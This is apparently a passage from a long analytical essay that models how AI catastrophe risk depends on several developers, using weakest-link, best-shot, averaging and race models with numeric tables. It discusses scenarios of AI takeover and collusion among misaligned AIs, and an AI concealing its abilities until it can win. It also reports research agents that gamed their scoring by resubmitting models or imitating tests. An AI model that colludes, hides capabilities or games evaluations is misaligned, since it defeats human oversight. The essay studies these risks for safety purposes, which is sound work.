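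Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks even this low standard is out of reach, mainly because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Anyone who agrees can expect a catastrophe even if no developer is unusually careless. The weakest-link argument makes the most difference to people who think alignment is moderately hard, so that the best developers will probably succeed but the worst may not.

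### More developers cross the threshold

The floor includes only developers above the dangerous-capability threshold, so it can change as capability spreads. When only one developer is above the threshold, the minimum, mean and maximum are the same. They start to differ when a second developer crosses it.

Suppose the five developers with scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9 cross one at a time, in the order shown here.

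| Developers above the threshold | Floor | Mean | Top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6, 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 6, 9, 5 | 5 | 6.7 | 9 |
| 6, 9, 5, 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 6, 9, 5, 4, 2 | 2 | 5.2 | 9 |

If the alignment difficulty is 4, a weakest-link world is safe until the fifth and last developer has dangerous AI. A government that reviewed the record just before then would find four developers with dangerous AI and no catastrophe. It might conclude that the least competent developer was not a concern, which would be true of those four but not of the fifth. Newcomers never raise the lowest level of safety competence among developers with dangerous AI, so that level rises only if the least competent developers improve or drop out.

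Yudkowsky's timetable has the number of dangerous actors rising from one to six in two years. If each actor's competence is drawn at random from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, the expected competence of the weakest falls from 5 to 1.4 over that period. The chance that all of them score at least 4 falls from 60 per cent to 5 per cent. This assumes that latecomers are neither better nor worse than the leader. They might be better, because they can copy methods the leader has published, or worse, because they skipped safety work to catch up. Yudkowsky gives no calculation behind the two years or the five additional actors, and the actual lags between developers would have to be measured.

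Each developer also has to succeed more than once. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) points out that people may build a still more powerful AI after the first one powerful enough to take over, and they have to get that right too. Suppose five developers each build one new dangerous model a year for ten years, and each model is safe with an independent probability of 99 per cent. The chance that all fifty are safe is 61 per cent. Assuming full independence is too pessimistic, since a method that worked on one model will often work on the next.

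The number of dangerous developers may not keep growing. If the threshold for danger is a fixed ability, such as designing a virus that could cause a pandemic, then cheaper computing and better algorithms bring more developers past it every year. But if AI is dangerous only when it is much stronger than whatever opposes it, the threshold rises as everyone else's AI improves. A developer that reaches the leader's present level in two years will face the defences of that time, and may be less of a threat than the leader is today.

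### One AI alone, or several together

Carlsmith's 2024 essay sorts AI takeover scenarios by how many systems have to take part. He starts from a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. An AI has this advantage *unilaterally* if it could take over without help from other AIs. A group has it through *coordination* if its members could take over by working together. In what he calls the *correlation* cases, humanity loses control because the AIs all seek power within the same period, short or long, without working together.

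The unilateral case supports the weakest-link rule, because a single AI that tries to take over is enough to cause a catastrophe. The other cases weaken the rule if the AIs have to come from different developers. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if at least k developers fail. The world is then as safe as its k-th least competent developer. This is the weakest-link rule when k = 1, and the best-shot rule when k equals the number of developers, since one developer's success is enough to prevent the catastrophe.

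The table uses the same five scores except in its last two columns, where every developer has a 10 per cent chance of failure. Failures are independent in the first of these columns, and in the second the developers succeed or fail together half the time.

| Failures needed (k) | World's score | Risk, independent | Risk, half shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 41% | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 8% | 9% |
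| 3 | 5 | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.05% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

If failures are independent, a world that can survive one failure but not two has a fifth of the risk of a world that can't survive any. If developers tend to fail together, the reduction is smaller, and being able to survive a third or fourth failure adds little. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith finds it plausible that failures are somewhat correlated even between companies, because they train their models with similar techniques.

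That essay also lists what anyone predicting a joint takeover has to explain. All the AIs involved must be misaligned and able to coordinate. They must also prefer a deal with one another to a deal with people, although sharing power with AIs that have different goals leaves less for each. If the AIs act separately, there must be a reason they all turn against people at about the same time, since a long gap gives people time to respond to one before the next begins.

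One AI going rogue could lead others to do the same. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith imagines that company A's model goes rogue, and that company B's model also goes rogue when people turn to it for help. He suggests this might happen because the first attempt throws the world into disorder and makes a second more likely to succeed, or because other AIs join in to get a share of the gains. A careless developer's AI could then set off a catastrophe that it was too weak to cause alone.

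It also matters whether we count AI systems or developers. The 2025 essay suggests treating every copy of a model as a separate AI. By that definition, a takeover by ten thousand copies of the careless company's model is a joint effort, but it still requires only one careless company. Copies of one model are also very likely to share its faults. The need for many AIs therefore weakens the weakest-link rule only when those AIs can't all come from the same developer.

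Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no AI can ever take over alone, and that they may well succeed. But the most obvious defence against a superintelligent hacker is another superintelligence, and the same goes for armies and for supervising AI assistants. With this kind of defence, safety no longer depends on every single AI system, but it does depend on the defending AIs not turning against people together.

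Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs could reason about one another's code and make agreements that humans couldn't take part in. He expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would therefore cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on misaligned AIs to keep each other in check. The objection is weaker if competent developers have built some of the AIs that guard against the others, because an AI that reliably does what people intend would refuse such an agreement.

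A misaligned AI also might not attempt a takeover. Carlsmith distinguishes takeovers that are very likely to succeed from those that only have some chance. An AI can ignore the consequences of failure when success is very likely, but otherwise it may achieve more of its own goals by continuing to work as its developers want. A careless developer's AI is therefore most dangerous when it is so far ahead of everyone else's that a takeover attempt is very unlikely to fail.

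### Could the world contain one failure?

MIRI gives several reasons for thinking that nobody could stop a misaligned superintelligence. If it thought ten thousand times as fast as a person, it would do about two hundred years of scientific work in a week. It would hide its abilities until it was ready to win. It could also prepare many attacks at once, and only one would have to work.

The opponents in this comparison are people, but Carlsmith expects the first superintelligence to arrive in a world that slightly weaker AIs have already changed. Earlier models at the same company could have improved its security and might be helping to supervise the new system. A careless company would presumably make less use of them, but its competitors would have powerful AIs of their own. Carlsmith leaves open how much a superintelligence could do against large numbers of fast, slightly weaker AIs.

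Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. His example is Kim Jong Un, whom he describes as probably one of the most misaligned people who ever lived. By Barak's account, North Korea has more than 50 nuclear bombs and might well have ruled the world if it had existed in its present form 200 years ago. Today it is poor and isolated. Barak infers that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others. He grants that humanity would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy us.

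He measures intelligence in computing power and divides it between attack, defence and ordinary business. He expects the present order to hold as long as defence dominates attack, because AI strengthens both sides. He also thinks very large attacks are disproportionately hard. For instance, killing a thousand people in a single terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. Aligned superintelligences should also discover dangerous technologies first and have time to prepare, if they dominate unaligned ones.

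If Barak is right, a careless developer's size matters as well as its competence. One with 2 per cent of the world's computing power might be a manageable threat, while one with 40 per cent could be fatal. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing a world with a single superintelligence that has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with a world of many superintelligences, 10 per cent of which are aligned. It considers the second world safer, because humanity may survive if a critical mass of the AIs are on its side. Ten per cent is well short of the dominance Barak requires, so the two arguments differ on how much failure the world can tolerate.

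The best reply to Barak is that the defenders have to cope with every dangerous technology, and there may be many. If superintelligent AI produces a century's worth of inventions in a few years, several new ways to kill billions of people may appear at nearly the same time. If there are ten such technologies, and the defenders have an independent 95 per cent chance of coping with each, their chance of coping with all ten is about 60 per cent. The weakest-link rule then applies to technologies, because a defence that is overwhelming on average can still fail against one of them, and one failure is enough for a catastrophe.

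Extra computing power doesn't necessarily close the gap, just as all the world's resources couldn't have deflected an asteroid in 1825. One commenter on Barak's post also doubted that the balance has been stable so far, because the number of people one malicious person can kill seems to have grown with technology.

North Korea supports Barak's case only in part. Its far stronger opponents didn't stop it from building nuclear weapons, and they rely heavily on its leaders' fear of retaliation to deter an attack. An AI that can copy itself onto computers around the world may have much less to fear. The example shows that a dangerous and badly outmatched actor can be deterred, but not that others could stop it once it attacked.

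Still, Barak's central point is sound. No fixed level of intelligence makes a single misaligned system fatal in all circumstances, so premises 3 and 4 depend on the capabilities everyone else has. They are most plausible if the careless developer is in the lead, or if some form of attack takes few resources and is nearly impossible to block, and least plausible if that developer is small and well behind and the others have already put aligned AI to work on defence. Barak doesn't claim that safety is guaranteed, and his argument relies on ways of checking that the defenders' systems do what people want.

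### Variation as a danger in itself

Where the weakest-link rule holds, differences between developers are dangerous even if the average developer is good. Five developers who all score 6 have the same mean as five who score 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9. But with the S-shaped curve and an alignment difficulty of 3, the world's chance of safety is 78 per cent with the equal group and 22 per cent with the unequal one.

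This is because competence above the required level brings diminishing returns. A developer with a score of 6 already has a 95 per cent chance of success at this difficulty. Raising the score by three can add at most 5 percentage points, while lowering it by four cuts the chance to 27 per cent, so the best developer's gain can't make up for the worst developer's loss. Under the best-shot rule, differences in competence help. At a difficulty of 8, the chance that at least one developer succeeds is 47 per cent with the equal group and 89 per cent with the unequal one.

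In a weakest-link world, the danger can grow even as developers become more competent on average. If competence follows a bell curve, the least competent of five developers is expected to fall about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. With a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, that developer's expected competence is about 4.8. If the mean rises to 7 but the standard deviation doubles, it drops slightly, to about 4.7. With twenty developers, the least competent is expected to fall about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the same change lowers its expected competence from about 4.1 to 3.3.

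Reckless and cautious companies also have unequal influence. A reckless company can release a dangerous system without anyone's agreement, but an unusually cautious one can hold back only its own. One of each therefore doesn't leave the world where two ordinary companies would. This is a reason to worry about companies under the control of a single person, since a committee is more likely to dilute an extreme attitude to risk. (It would dilute extreme caution too, but under the weakest-link rule that loss costs less.)

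A company's competence can also change from year to year. MIRI cites OpenAI, which announced a team for aligning superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later, after mass resignations. We can't tell from one episode how common such changes are, but even if they are rare at any one company, they are more likely to happen somewhere in an industry with many companies.

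## When can the most competent developer protect everyone?

One company's safety work does not by itself make another company's AI safer, so the best-shot rule holds only if the best developer can also protect people from the other companies' AI. It could do this by *sharing* a method it finds for making AI safe, which the others then adopt. It could also do this by *guarding*, which means building an aligned AI and using it to defend the world against the others' failures or to hold back their dangerous projects.

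The most competent developer can protect everyone by sharing a safety method only if the method works on other companies' models and rivals are willing to pay the cost of using it. The developer must also invent the method early enough for rivals to apply it before their own systems become dangerous. It doesn't need to have the most capable AI if its method works on systems stronger than its own.

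The most competent developer can protect everyone from a careless developer's AI only if its own AI is far enough ahead, defence can match attack, and it has the authority to act. If each condition independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding, all three hold only about half the time. Even then, the most competent developer's own AI could turn out to be misaligned.

### A perfect method can still fail

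Sharing safety methods has two stages, discovery and adoption. Discovery depends on the most competent developer, but if a single failure can cause a catastrophe, adoption depends on the least willing developer among those above the dangerous-capability threshold.

Suppose a method costs a developer a share t of its profits and raises its competence to m if it was lower. A developer adopts the method if t is no more than the largest share it would give up for safety. For the developers with competence scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, let that share be 3, 10, 12, 20 and 30 per cent respectively. One laboratory publishes a perfect method (m = 10) that costs 8 per cent of profits, and another publishes a good one (m = 7.5) that costs 2 per cent. The last column of the table uses the S-shaped curve and an alignment difficulty of 5.

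| Methods on offer | Scores afterwards | Minimum | Mean | Chance that all five succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 | 2 | 5.2 | 0.5% |
| Perfect, costs 8% | 2, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 5% |
| Good, costs 2% | 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 9 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 72% |
| Both | 7.5, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 90% |

Four of the five developers adopt the perfect method, but the careless one does not, so the minimum score stays at 2. The cheaper method does far better under the weakest-link rule because the careless developer will adopt it. Under the averaging rule, the perfect method does better, scoring 8.4 against 7.8. Cutting the cost of the perfect method to 3 per cent would be better than any option in the table, since all five developers would then score 10 and the chance that all of them succeed would be 97 per cent.

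A cheap safety method is preferable to a better one only if it is good enough. At a difficulty of 9, a competence of 7.5 gives each developer less than a one in five chance of success, so the better method is needed, and it must be cheap enough for every developer to adopt.

### The alignment tax

What a developer gives up to make an AI system aligned is usually called the alignment tax. *Alignment tax*, a page on the LessWrong forum, describes the extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, an aligned system loses all of its performance, so developers have to choose between unaligned AI and no AI. The page credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with two ways of dealing with a tax between these extremes: make developers more willing to accept it, or make it smaller. In the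 example, the careless developer adopts the perfect method if it becomes willing to accept a tax five percentage points higher, or if the tax falls by five points.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the tax into lost performance, the expense of development (researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback) and the delay before a model is ready to deploy. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, drew a similar distinction between performance, cost and date to explain how unaligned AIs might outcompete aligned ones. Publishing a method removes much of the development expense for everyone else, because the inventor has already paid for the research. Each adopter still has to bear the loss of performance and the delay in its own products. A month's delay would erase a one-month lead but matter little to a developer that is a year ahead.

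*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reducing the tax by reserving expensive, very safe agents for the less than 1 per cent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If the safe agent costs twenty times as much as an ordinary one and handles 1 per cent of the work, total costs rise by 19 per cent, compared with 1,900 per cent if it handled all of it. But the developer has to know which tasks are dangerous, and careless developers are the most likely to get that wrong.

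It would be better still if safe AI were the better product. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave of the research non-profit FAR AI argues that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model", especially where criminals can pick whichever model is easiest to misuse (Gleave, 2025). With more developers near the frontier and little international regulation, he wants safety techniques so good that everyone would use them without being required to. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. No law requires RLHF, but a company that didn't use it would be at a disadvantage.

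*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* uses the same example and adds that early investment can lower a high alignment tax, as it lowered the price of solar power from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, also thinks that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools.

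RLHF shows that a safety technique can spread to practically every major developer without compulsion. But developers who adopt a technique for commercial reasons may not adopt the part that prevents a catastrophe. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that OpenAI first used RLHF to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible, and only later to make it harmless. A tester of the earlier version found that it tried to satisfy any request, however vile, and it once suggested assassinating named leaders in the field of AI. Customers pay for helpfulness, so a careless developer could use RLHF only to make its model helpful.

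Developers may also adopt a method more or less properly. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* models a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. If that developer picks the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost, methods that sacrifice less usefulness lead directly to more safety. But a company under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff may pick whatever satisfies them, which may not be what reduces the risk. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, therefore favours techniques that still work when a company isn't sincerely trying to make them work. In the model, m then differs between adopters. If the good method gives 7.5 to a developer that applies it properly but 4 to one that does it for show, the careless developer's adoption raises the minimum only to 4.

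### Evidence that developers can discover methods

Much of the optimism about discovery rests on using AI to do the research. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to MIRI's arguments, imagines 10,000 AI copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers working at ten times human speed. They would do 100,000 researcher-years of work a year, and in about three months would match the highest estimate for all AI safety work so far. Each generation of AI would only have to align a slightly more capable successor. Critics replied that the plan assumes what it has to prove, because someone must first align the AIs doing the research, and people can't reward good alignment research unless they can recognise it. The essay answers that the process can start with AI that developers trust only with research tasks about a year long. Much of the disagreement between the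 two sides is about whether even that is achievable.

For problems that people can already measure, there is now experimental evidence. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour:

- sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief)
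- compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise)
- obeying instructions hidden in the data that the model processes
- power seeking
- deception
- claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five research agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the others' results, proposed a method and trained a small open model with it for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests. The score was a geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that failed to improve any one of the tests scored zero. The program also disqualified methods that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability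 to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, and the rules forbade them to copy answers from a stronger model.

On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's result on a test the agents didn't know about. The selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases they reduced the misbehaviour in Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through adversarial conversations.

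For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average), each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They spent up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30, covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, and the humans 20 per cent.

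The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of their advantage is luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, so the agents had a weak baseline to beat. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and more at stake, might also have done better. The experiment is more convincing as evidence that AI can search through many ideas cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans received $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

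An attempt closer to the frontier used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that brought the model's score to 65 per cent on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, so the 65 per cent may overstate how well its method works.

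The work also appeared under the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the narrower "well-characterized" describes the result better, because the agents need a test to improve on and nobody has a good test for a failure that has yet to appear. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that on tasks people can't easily check, automated research may look convincing and still contain critical errors, leaving developers confident in a system that isn't aligned. If every developer adopted the same method with such an error, they would all fail, leaving no aligned AI to guard against the misaligned ones.

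The most useful detail for the two-stage case is that the methods worked on other companies' models, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The code is public, as is the code for two earlier Anthropic projects, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues). So a leading developer can discover methods that work on other companies' models, and will sometimes share them freely.

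None of this shows that other developers will use them. Applying the method to a small model takes few resources, but Chen and colleagues measured only three kinds of capability, so they may have missed a loss of performance. They also didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training, which a rival would probably want to do. Running the agents safely also takes some competence. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but some built training data that imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. No cheating attempt became a reported method, but a developer that downloaded the code and switched off the monitoring would have less assurance of that.

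### Why solved alignment may not be enough

Even a method that everyone adopts could leave the world in danger. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society. Suppose a company can earn $10 billion from a system whose failure would do $1,000 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $50 billion. The company gains from a release whenever the chance of failure is below 20 per cent. If its earnings are the only benefit, society gains only when the chance is below 1 per cent. A method that cuts the chance of failure from 30 to 10 per cent therefore makes society worse off, because the company releases a system it would otherwise have shelved, with expected damage of $100 billion. A cheap, moderately good method could lead several developers to release such systems at once.

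Guest and colleagues also describe a "bad principal" problem, in which an AI that reliably does what its developer intends is more dangerous because the developer intends harm. In the five-developer model, all five could exceed the alignment difficulty and one could still use its AI to attack the others or seize power. Guest and colleagues still consider alignment work very valuable, and think governments can deal with these problems through licensing, better security and limits on who can get very capable AI. But sharing a method doesn't provide these controls on other developers.

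### Defending the world against other developers

Guarding could cope with both problems because it doesn't depend on the careless developer's cooperation, but how well it works depends on the kind of attack. Gleave expects AI to help defenders in cybersecurity, because it can find and repair weaknesses in software and make it practical to prove that important components are secure. Against chemical and biological weapons, he puts more weight on safeguards in the AI models, because people "are a lot more expensive and harder to patch than software". A leading developer could thus protect the whole world's software from a careless rival's AI on its own, but it would be much less able to protect people from an engineered virus, so every developer would need good safeguards against that threat.

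Protecting everyone also takes time. If a guardian needs six months to develop and deploy defences, and the careless developer is four months behind, the world is exposed for two months. The guardian could instead use its lead to stop the rival from building a dangerous system, as Yudkowsky thinks the leader would have to. The guardian then wouldn't need to be as confident in its defences, but it would need far more power over other people.

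### One Western project or several?

These questions came together in a debate about whether the West should have a single AGI project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging the existing projects or closing all but the leading one. If the surviving project kept the competence of one of the original five, the result could be no worse than before under the weakest-link rule and no better than before under the best-shot rule. (China's developers would remain in either case, and Forethought, a research organisation, expects that they would speed up in response.)

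In the online discussion of the essay, a critic compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs. More projects mean more draws, and the critic thought that one bad draw could be fatal because humanity is easier to destroy than to protect. People are easy to kill, so a misaligned AI might gain control just by threatening a few of them. In the critic's view, an aligned AI that arrived three months earlier wouldn't help much.

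One of the essay's authors replied that it was also plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch". A single responsible laboratory could share a solution to alignment, produce strong evidence that ordinary training leads to power-seeking AI, or show that safe development can be profitable. Other companies would then have no excuse. The critic estimated that these achievements, if they happened, would have about a 75, 30 and 20 per cent chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe. The critic doubted that a company would share a solution, mainly because it would have to give valuable secrets to its competitors. The critic also suspected that the evidence would work mostly by persuading governments to stop the other projects, which is already a form of central control.

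The author preferred a world with five projects, two of which have solved alignment, to a world with a single project that has a 40 per cent chance of solving it. The five-project world is certainly safe under a strict best-shot rule and certainly doomed under a strict weakest-link rule, while the single-project world has a 40 per cent chance of being safe under either. The author is therefore right if the two successful projects have a better than 40 per cent chance of protecting the world from the other three. That chance may fall over time. The author thought one good laboratory could make the decisive difference for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. Sharing works best while the world can still survive a rival's failure, which is a reason to spread good methods early.

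Theft could erase a guardian's lead. A commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project*, the forum version of the essay, argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one, because a thief needs to break into only one of them. Forethought had already argued in the essay that a single project would be a bigger prize and attract more serious attacks. It considers the overall effect on theft unclear.

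Forethought's main objection to a single project is political. A sole developer would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. A small group could more easily give the AI secret loyalties, and the project's closer ties to the US government would make a coup easier. Internal checks might help, but the project could drop them once it was powerful enough, whereas competition doesn't depend on the project's goodwill. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very uncertain. It puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and someone who puts it at 50 per cent could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

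The same objection applies to any guardian, including a private company that gets far ahead without a government's help. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improves fast enough. Several readers of the earlier essay also worried that a government that creates a single project may appoint someone careless to run it. The guardian's power matters less if it only has to give away security patches, which others are free to refuse. Shutting down every dangerous project would take the powers of a government, and a guardian would have to rely on those powers more the more AI favours attack over defence.

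## When does the average developer, or the first to finish, decide?

When no single failure can ruin the world and no single success can protect it, the outcome depends on how safe AI is on the whole, either because harm builds up from many systems or because a balance of power holds only while most AI is safe. A different kind of average applies when a single developer will determine the outcome but nobody knows yet which one.

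### Harm that builds up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs gradually weaken institutions, markets and social trust. Eventually a modest shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. Kasirzadeh argues that this pathway deserves serious attention, but leaves its probability for separate study.

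*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar build-up in everyday use of AI. Harm may grow through repeated conversations and decisions even if no single event clearly breaks a safety requirement, so it is hard to trace to any one cause. The scenario is illustrative and does not show that every system develops this way.

If harm grows in proportion to use, an average describes it well. Let uᵢ be developer i's share of all AI use, hᵢ the disruption its systems cause per billion uses, and N the total number of uses in billions. The disruption in a year is then

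N × (u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + uₙhₙ)

The part in brackets is an average weighted by use, so a developer's popularity matters as much as its competence. Suppose developers with scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9 have 5, 10, 15, 30 and 40 per cent of all use. Their weighted average is 6.65. If the least and most competent developers swapped shares, the average would fall to 4.2, even though no developer's safety work had changed. Developers below the dangerous-capability threshold count too, because a weak chatbot with a billion users can cause many small harms.

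The total amount of use also matters, because disruption can grow even as the average system becomes safer. Suppose society can repair 50 units of disruption a year, and 100 billion uses a year cause 0.5 units per billion, or 50 in total. If use then triples while the average harm per use halves, disruption rises to 75 units a year and 25 go unrepaired. A society that collapses under a backlog of 200 units would then last eight years.

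A weighted average is only a first approximation, because Kasirzadeh expects disruptions to amplify one another. For example, a false rumour does more damage where people have already stopped trusting the news. A small developer whose system runs a power grid could also do harm far out of proportion to its share of use.

### A balance of power

The other case follows from Barak's argument, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, that the damage an unaligned AI can do depends on how strong everyone else is. Suppose the world is safe as long as aligned AI has at least two thirds of all computing power, and five developers have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of it. If the largest developer fails, the result is a catastrophe, because only 60 per cent of computing power is left with aligned AI. If the developer with 30 per cent fails, the world stays safe only if nobody else fails. The three smallest developers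 can all fail together without causing a catastrophe.

If each developer has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, this world has an 88 per cent chance of being safe, compared with 59 per cent under the weakest-link rule. If each developer instead has 20 per cent of the computing power, the chance rises to 92 per cent, because the world can then survive any one failure. The expected share of aligned computing power is 90 per cent in both cases, so the average alone doesn't determine the risk.

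The two-thirds figure is invented, and the true required share could be much higher, because unaligned AI might threaten to release an engineered plague, a strategy that AI acting for people would not copy. If the required share is above 95 per cent, even the smallest developer's failure is fatal and the weakest-link rule applies again.

### One winner, not yet known

Under the first-finisher rule, every possible winner contributes to the risk until the race is over. Let wᵢ be the probability that developer i finishes first and qᵢ the probability that its AI is safe if it does. Exactly one developer finishes first, so the w's add up to 1 and the world's chance of safety is

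w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

If the first developer to finish decides the outcome, the probability of safe AI is the average of the developers' safety probabilities, weighted by their chances of finishing first. Suppose developers A, B and C have chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of finishing first, and safety probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The result is 0.54 + 0.21 + 0.03 = 0.78. With the same safety probabilities, the weakest-link rule gives 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.19, and the best-shot rule gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.98.

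The last three columns of the table show how many percentage points the world's safety rises when one developer's q rises by one percentage point.

| Developer | w | q | First-finisher gain | Weakest-link gain | Best-shot gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Under the first-finisher rule, the gain equals w, so improving the developer most likely to win helps most, regardless of its current competence. In this example, that developer is A, which is also the most competent. If A and C swapped their chances of winning, the world's safety would fall to 0.48, and improving C would help most.

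On the S-shaped curve, though, A has little left to gain, so a small increase in *competence* raises the world's safety slightly more at B than at A (0.063 versus 0.054 per point). Helping the developer most likely to finish first raises safety most, unless that developer is already almost certain to succeed at safety.

Under the first-finisher rule, it also matters who wins. Moving one percentage point of winning chance from C to A adds 0.6 points of safety, as much as making A's AI one point safer. Under the weakest-link rule, delaying C adds no safety unless C improves in the meantime or never finishes.

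### A model of the race

So far the w's and q's have been independent. In a real race, a developer can raise its chance of winning by spending less time on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the standard model of this trade-off.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability x, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is x − s, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect these probabilities.

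A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − E, where E is the enmity between teams. At E = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at E = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The upper limit µ sets how much capability matters compared with caution. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes µ as capturing the difficulty of developing the AI "relative to the difficulty of achieving full safety". When µ is large, capability decides most races, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. Skimping can easily decide the race when µ is small.

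For each of three states of knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

**No team knows its own capability or any other team's.** If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally cautious rival is worth s − (1 − E)s = Es, so the expected gain is εEs/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n and its AI is now less safe by ε. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(En), which is the safety level teams choose unless it is above 1, in which case they choose total safety.

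**Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability x chooses s = x/(En − E + 1), again capped at 1. More capable teams are more cautious, because they are likely to win without taking risks.

**Every team knows every team's capability.** Only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, now matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can draw level only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ. It prefers to lose, which it values at (1 − E)s, as long as s is no more than Δ/E. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/E, up to 1. With maximum enmity (E = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster to stay in front.

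The formulas for the overall risk of disaster give these results:

| µ | Enmity E | Teams | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
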